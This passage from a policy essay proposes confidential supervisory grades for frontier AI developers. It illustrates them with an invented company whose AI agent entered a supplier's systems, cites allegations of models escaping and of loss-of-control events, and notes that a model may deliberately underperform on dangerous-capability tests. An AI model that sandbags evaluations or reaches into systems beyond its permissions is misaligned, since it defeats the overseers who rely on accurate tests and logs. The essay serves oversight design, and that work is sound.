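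This is a lot of evidence, but it leaves out some of a developer's most valuable secrets. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that supervisors should see whatever the company's own safety team relies on, such as logs and the reasoning that models write out as they work. It also suggests that supervisors would have little use for training algorithms.

Governance is the component most likely to look better on paper than in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found almost no mention of internal audit in developers' frameworks. Anthropic promised in its framework to have an outside review about once a year. That review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures, so an examiner who relied on it wouldn't learn whether the procedures worked.

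The deeper an examination goes, the more an examiner can trust the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors spend weeks or a few months on one system and take most of the company's statements on trust, for perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. They can catch obvious faults, but not a gap between what the company writes and what it does. The next level takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors rerun some of the company's tests and read its decision records, so they can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a hidden training run or a sustained deception. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, and Brundage and colleagues thought neither was feasible in January 2026. They consider all these cost estimates very uncertain.

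Most of the evidence in the table requires at least the second level. A 2 from three weeks of interviews would look the same as a 2 from six months of testing, so each grade should come with a statement of how deep the examination went.

### Grading an invented company

Tarnbrook is an imaginary developer that sells access to its models and uses hundreds of AI agents for its own research.

| Component | Grade | What examiners found |
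|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | 2 | They reran 12 of its 80 tests and got matching results, but one biology test was out of date |
| Safeguards against misuse | 2 | Hired experts took four days to get past the filters, and Tarnbrook fixed the gap within a week |
| Security of model weights | 1 | Two people must approve any copy, and a hired team failed to steal one |
| Oversight of internally used models | 3 | Monitors cover two-thirds of the agents, and serious alerts can wait a week |
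| Incident response | 4 | Tarnbrook learned from a supplier, nine days late, that an agent had entered the supplier's systems, and then searched only one day's logs |
| Governance | 2 | The board sees bad results, and the head of safety once delayed a launch, but records of smaller decisions are thin |

The rating of 4 has a real parallel. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four nonprofits that are suing the leading developers, alleges that OpenAI did not discover its models' July escape until days after it happened.

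Tarnbrook's six grades average 2.3, which rounds to 2. Another developer with four 2s and two 3s would have the same average without any serious weakness. If Tarnbrook's directors saw only a rating of 2, they would not learn that the company doesn't know what its agents have been doing.

Using the worst grade would make the composite a 4. This has some logic because a catastrophe can happen by separate routes, and strength on one doesn't block another. Excellent security for the model weights, for example, doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing the model. If three independent routes carried yearly risks of 1%, 1% and 10%, the total risk would be about 12%, most of it from the worst route. But this method would also give Tarnbrook the same composite as a developer that had a 4 for everything, and Tarnbrook could improve its oversight of internal models from a 3 to a 1 without changing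 its composite.

An examiner might choose a 3, as the bank definitions would suggest for a firm with one component at 4. The examiner could reason that four components are sound but the two weak ones make each other worse, since poor monitoring lets incidents happen and poor response means nobody learns from them. A colleague could argue for a 4 on the grounds that a company that barely searches its logs can't show that its other controls work. Both arguments are reasonable, and someone who saw only the 3 couldn't tell how the examiner had weighed them or which component had caused the concern.

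Tarnbrook's board would get more use from a written finding than from a composite rating. Examiners could tell the company to search all its agents' logs since January for times the agents entered outside systems, report the results within thirty days, and have someone on call to read serious alerts. A director can check whether staff have done those things. A composite is more useful when there are many findings, as there were at Silicon Valley Bank, because directors may not be able to tell whether 31 faults together amount to a nuisance or an emergency.

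### How long it would take to test the ratings

Suppose the ratings work, so that well-rated developers have a serious incident in 5% of years and badly rated ones in 15%. A researcher who didn't know this would want a test with only a 5% chance of finding a difference if none existed, and an 80% chance of finding this one. Statisticians call these 5% significance and 80% power. The standard formula gives the number of developer-years needed in each group:

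*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The middle bracket measures the expected chance variation, and the denominator is the square of the gap.

With eight developers, four with good ratings and four with bad ones, collecting 137 developer-years per group would take about 34 years. If six had good ratings and two had bad ones, it would take about 56 years. If badly rated developers had incidents in 30% of years, six times the rate of the others, it would still take about eight years with an even split.

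These figures are optimistic. They treat each year at a company as independent, but a careless company probably stays careless for years. They also assume that a bad grade doesn't lead the developer to fix the fault, though a supervisor would want it to. And no supervisor would keep the same criteria for 34 years in a field that changes this quickly.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so a test that counts them could produce a result sooner. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an agent entering an outside system and doing no damage. If well-rated developers had a near miss in 30% of years and badly rated developers in 60%, the test would need about 39 developer-years per group, or ten years with eight developers. There seem to be plenty of near misses to count, since the nonprofits' complaint cites reports that several developers were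 investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar loss-of-control events by their models.

But someone has to decide what counts as a near miss. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. Someone also has to notice the events and report them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. If badly rated developers in the example noticed near misses in only half of the years that had one, their recorded rate would fall from 60% to 30%, and the difference between the groups would disappear.

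A supervisor could correct for this by planting harmless fake incidents in a developer's logs. If it planted twenty and the developer found ten, the developer would probably be finding about half of its real incidents, so eight reported near misses would imply about sixteen. Software engineers use a similar method to estimate how many bugs they have missed. The method works only if the fakes are about as hard to find as the real incidents, and it takes staff time away from real alerts. It also wouldn't show that near misses and catastrophes have the same causes.

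### When a new model makes the grade obsolete

An annual grade would often describe a model that the developer had already replaced. If an examination takes three months, the oldest evidence is three months old when the grade appears and fifteen months old just before the next one, or nine months old on average. A developer that releases a model every four months would release about two models in those nine months.

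Some components of the rating would go out of date faster than others. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, but they would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, only once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger separate reviews, and software would be used to detect the fastest changes. Each conclusion would come with a list of the conditions it depends on and would lapse when they changed.

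Under such a scheme, Tarnbrook's grade of 1 for security might last a year, while its 2 for capability testing would lapse with the next model. The supervisor would then have to either combine grades of different ages or suspend the composite about three times a year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

The supervisor would also have to keep up with new models. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this problem about a proposed federal evaluation of new models, which would let a developer go ahead with a release if the evaluators missed their deadline. If examiners fell behind, Tarnbrook could spend much of the year without a current grade for its newest model.

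### Distortions and their remedies

Developers can improve their documents more easily than their practices. An examiner's best response is to choose a past launch at random and trace it from the first worrying test result to the release, reading the messages and interviewing the people involved. This is slow, skilled work, and it would raise the cost of an examination from that of the lowest level of assurance to that of the next. The developer's safety staff would also have to reconstruct old decisions instead of testing the next model.

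A developer might also hide bad results from examiners. By Prescott's argument, confidentiality should make this less tempting, but the temptation remains if a bad grade could delay a launch. Examiners can sample logs at random and compare a company's use of computing power with the models it has disclosed. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. These checks miss what people never write down. Finance workers are barred from discussing business on personal email or messaging services so that supervisors can read what they write, but the essay on continuous supervision points out that they can still talk privately in person.

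Protecting whistleblowers, and perhaps rewarding them, is therefore probably the best remedy for concealment. The supervisor would have to investigate mistaken and malicious tips as well as good ones, and whistleblowers may suffer serious consequences. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who alleges being illegally fired after raising safety concerns. Whistleblowers also can't reveal the result of a test that a company chose not to run, so the supervisor would need a list of tests that every developer must run.

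Developers will prepare for any test they can predict, so examiners can use private questions and run them where the developer can't watch. They can also put distinctive marker text in the test files to help detect later whether a model was trained on them. But a developer can't easily challenge a poor result on questions it has never seen, and the supervisor has to keep writing new questions, which makes scores hard to compare from year to year. Keeping the questions secret from the company may also not be enough, because a model can deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Examiners would need access to the model's internals to look for this.

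Grades can also improve without the companies getting any safer, as probably happened when the Federal Reserve changed what "well managed" meant. Private graders have an extra reason to be generous if developers choose them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on their judgement of a developer. A government supervisor could check its own grading by mixing a few old case files with the new ones each year, with the names and dates removed. If a file that got a 3 in 2027 got a 2 in 2030, standards had probably slipped. But old files would soon become less useful for this check. Examiners would recognise descriptions of obsolete models, and safeguards that deserved a 2 in 2027 might deserve a 3 once models had become more dangerous.

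Some of the usual remedies for capture make a supervisor less expert. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* quotes a list from Wills's full article, which includes moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, dividing the job between overlapping agencies, and appointing someone to argue the opposite case. A team of fifteen that followed the five-year rule would lose an average of three experienced people a year. A long ban on industry jobs would also discourage good candidates, since few employers other than AI companies need their skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for auditors, in which people who have recently left a developer could do narrow technical work but not lead the audit. For a supervisor with only eight companies to watch, overlapping agencies may be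 the best choice, because nobody would have to leave just as they became useful.

Finally, a good grade can reassure people too much. Secrecy keeps it from misleading customers, but it can still mislead directors, ministers and the examiners themselves, as Silicon Valley Bank's good liquidity grade did. The supervisor could print beside each grade how deep the examination went, what it left out and when the grade expires. But the more the supervisor adds, the more the grade loses the simplicity that made it attractive, and busy officials may still remember only the 2.

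### If Tarnbrook's grades leaked

Suppose a newspaper reports that Tarnbrook has a composite rating of 3 and an incident response rating of 4. The share price might drop sharply, but this would not resemble a bank run, because a company loses no cash when its shareholders sell to one another. The leak would do the most financial damage if Tarnbrook were about to raise money for new data centres, because investors could demand better terms or wait.

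Many investors already know AI is risky and buy anyway. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes buyers undeterred by public anxiety that the technology threatens lives and livelihoods. A mediocre grade might not change many of their minds. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. If investors react to a leaked grade the same way, Tarnbrook could protect itself by telling them about its weaknesses beforehand.

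Customers might be a bigger worry. A software company that rents Tarnbrook's model could switch to a rival within days or weeks. A hospital or government department would take longer, but it might pause new contracts while its lawyers asked what the rating of 4 meant. Under bank-style secrecy, Tarnbrook couldn't answer them without permission. The customers would then ask other developers for their ratings, and developers with good ratings would want to share them.

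Some of the company's safety staff would feel vindicated, and others might leave. Managers would want to know who was behind the leak. If they suspected the employees whom examiners had interviewed, those employees would say less to examiners next time, even if the leak had come from the supervisor's office.

Foreign rivals could quote the grade to Tarnbrook's customers abroad. Spies and criminals would be more interested in the component rating, since a 4 for incident response suggests that an intruder could go unnoticed for days. Tarnbrook's strong security offers some protection. If Tarnbrook had received the 4 for the security of its weights instead, thieves could have learned from the leak which developer to attack. The supervisor could keep the weight-security grade out of the main report and show it to only a few people, but then fewer directors and officials could press for improvements.

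The supervisor would have to refuse to comment on any reported grade. If it denied the false reports, its silence about the others would confirm them. This refusal would be hard on a developer rated 2 if a newspaper wrongly reported its grade as a 4.

### Secret grades and public shareholders

Several frontier developers now have public shareholders. CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, after SpaceX, the owner of xAI, raised $75 billion in June. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been public for much longer.

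Such companies must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a false or incomplete annual filing can lead to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private lawsuits or criminal charges. A misleading half-truth can also create liability.

If Tarnbrook sold shares to the public, its annual report might describe its incident response as "robust". Given its secret grade of 4, that could be a half-truth. Revealing the grade would break the secrecy rule, and keeping quiet would expose Tarnbrook to a lawsuit if the grade came out. Tarnbrook could delete the word "robust", but analysts compare each year's report with the last and might wonder why it was gone.

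Bank regulators have known about this conflict for years. When the Federal Reserve revised its secrecy rules in 2020, one commenter asked it to let banks disclose supervisory information without permission whenever they decided securities law required it. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) declined the request on the grounds that the question needed more thought and a common approach from all the banking agencies. That left banks to manage the conflict case by case.

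Silicon Valley Bank's former leaders are now in court over what they told investors. The *Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) argues, among other things, that they failed to fix problems identified in examiners' findings, which were secret until the Federal Reserve published them after the bank failed. According to KTMC (2025), a law firm for the investors, the complaint accuses the defendants of misrepresenting the bank's risk management in connection with eleven securities offerings. In June 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the claims against the bank's former leaders, its auditor KPMG and its underwriters, as Bloomberg Law's *KPMG, Underwriters, Leaders Stay in Silicon Valley Bank Suit* (2025) reported. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026) let the investors expand their case in August and again kept KPMG in it. Neither ruling establishes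 that anyone misled investors.

A bank may not normally show examination findings to the underwriters that sell its shares, which puts them in an awkward position. An AI developer's underwriters would have the same problem if its grades were secret.

The conflict gets worse as the penalties attached to a grade get heavier. A grade that only helps a supervisor plan its work may not be material, especially if the potential harm would fall on outsiders. In the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes. But if a grade of 4 delayed Tarnbrook's next model by three months, and the model would have earned $500 million a month, investors would want to know about the possible $1.5 billion loss. A supervisor can more easily keep a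 grade secret if the grade has no automatic consequences.

Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, three specialists in bank regulation who usually disagree with one another, accept confidentiality for information that securities law doesn't require a bank to disclose in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*. They also doubt that supervisory information is government property. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court distinguished the government's interests as a regulator from its interests as an owner. In an earlier case, a court had concluded that an FDIC employee who stole copies of banks' confidential resolution plans had deprived the agency only of the thumb drives that held them. A law that made AI developers' grades secret would therefore need to create a duty of confidentiality explicitly and specify what happens when securities law conflicts with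 it.

One solution would be to let a developer disclose the facts behind a grade while protecting it from lawsuits for withholding the grade. Tarnbrook could then tell investors that an agent had entered a supplier's systems and that the company had searched only one day's logs. Investors could form their own opinion without seeing the examiners'. The SEC could help by defining which AI incidents are material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes this, and its examples include systematic model failures and major outages. But such a definition wouldn't cover a weakness that hasn't yet caused an incident, and the SEC has so far declined to write disclosure rules specific to AI.

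### Three alternatives to a secret composite

The supervisor could issue the six component grades without combining them. Tarnbrook's board would see the 4 immediately, and examiners wouldn't have to decide how much good security makes up for poor incident response. But the examiners would face that decision as soon as the grades had consequences. If one 4 were enough to delay a launch, the worst grade would in effect be the composite. Tarnbrook would not face a delay if the rule required two 4s. The Federal Reserve's system for large banks has no composite, but its limit on how many deficient grades a "well managed" company may have has much the same effect. Leaked component grades would also give an attacker more information than a leaked composite.

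Written findings without a grade would tell Tarnbrook what to fix and by when. They would also be easier to check than a grade, since an examiner can return after thirty days and see whether the company has searched its logs. Tarnbrook couldn't make up for a fault by improving something unrelated. However, officials couldn't easily combine the findings to compare Tarnbrook with a rival or follow either company over time. Ranking each finding by urgency would help directors see what matters most, though each rank would itself be a small grade, tied to a specific fault and deadline.

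A public grade would remove most of the conflict with securities law, because every investor would see it. It would also let outsiders judge the supervisor. But developers would have more reason to hide problems, examiners might hesitate to give a 4, and thieves could see which developers had weak security.

Some evidence suggests that publicity improves safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a case in which AI companies reduced differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published those differences. Both disclosures contained measured facts rather than an examiner's overall opinion, and errors and mine injuries are common enough to count. The closest equivalent for Tarnbrook would be to publish the share of its agents that it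 monitors and the time it takes to read a serious alert. The supervisor would have to verify both figures but would not need to grade them.
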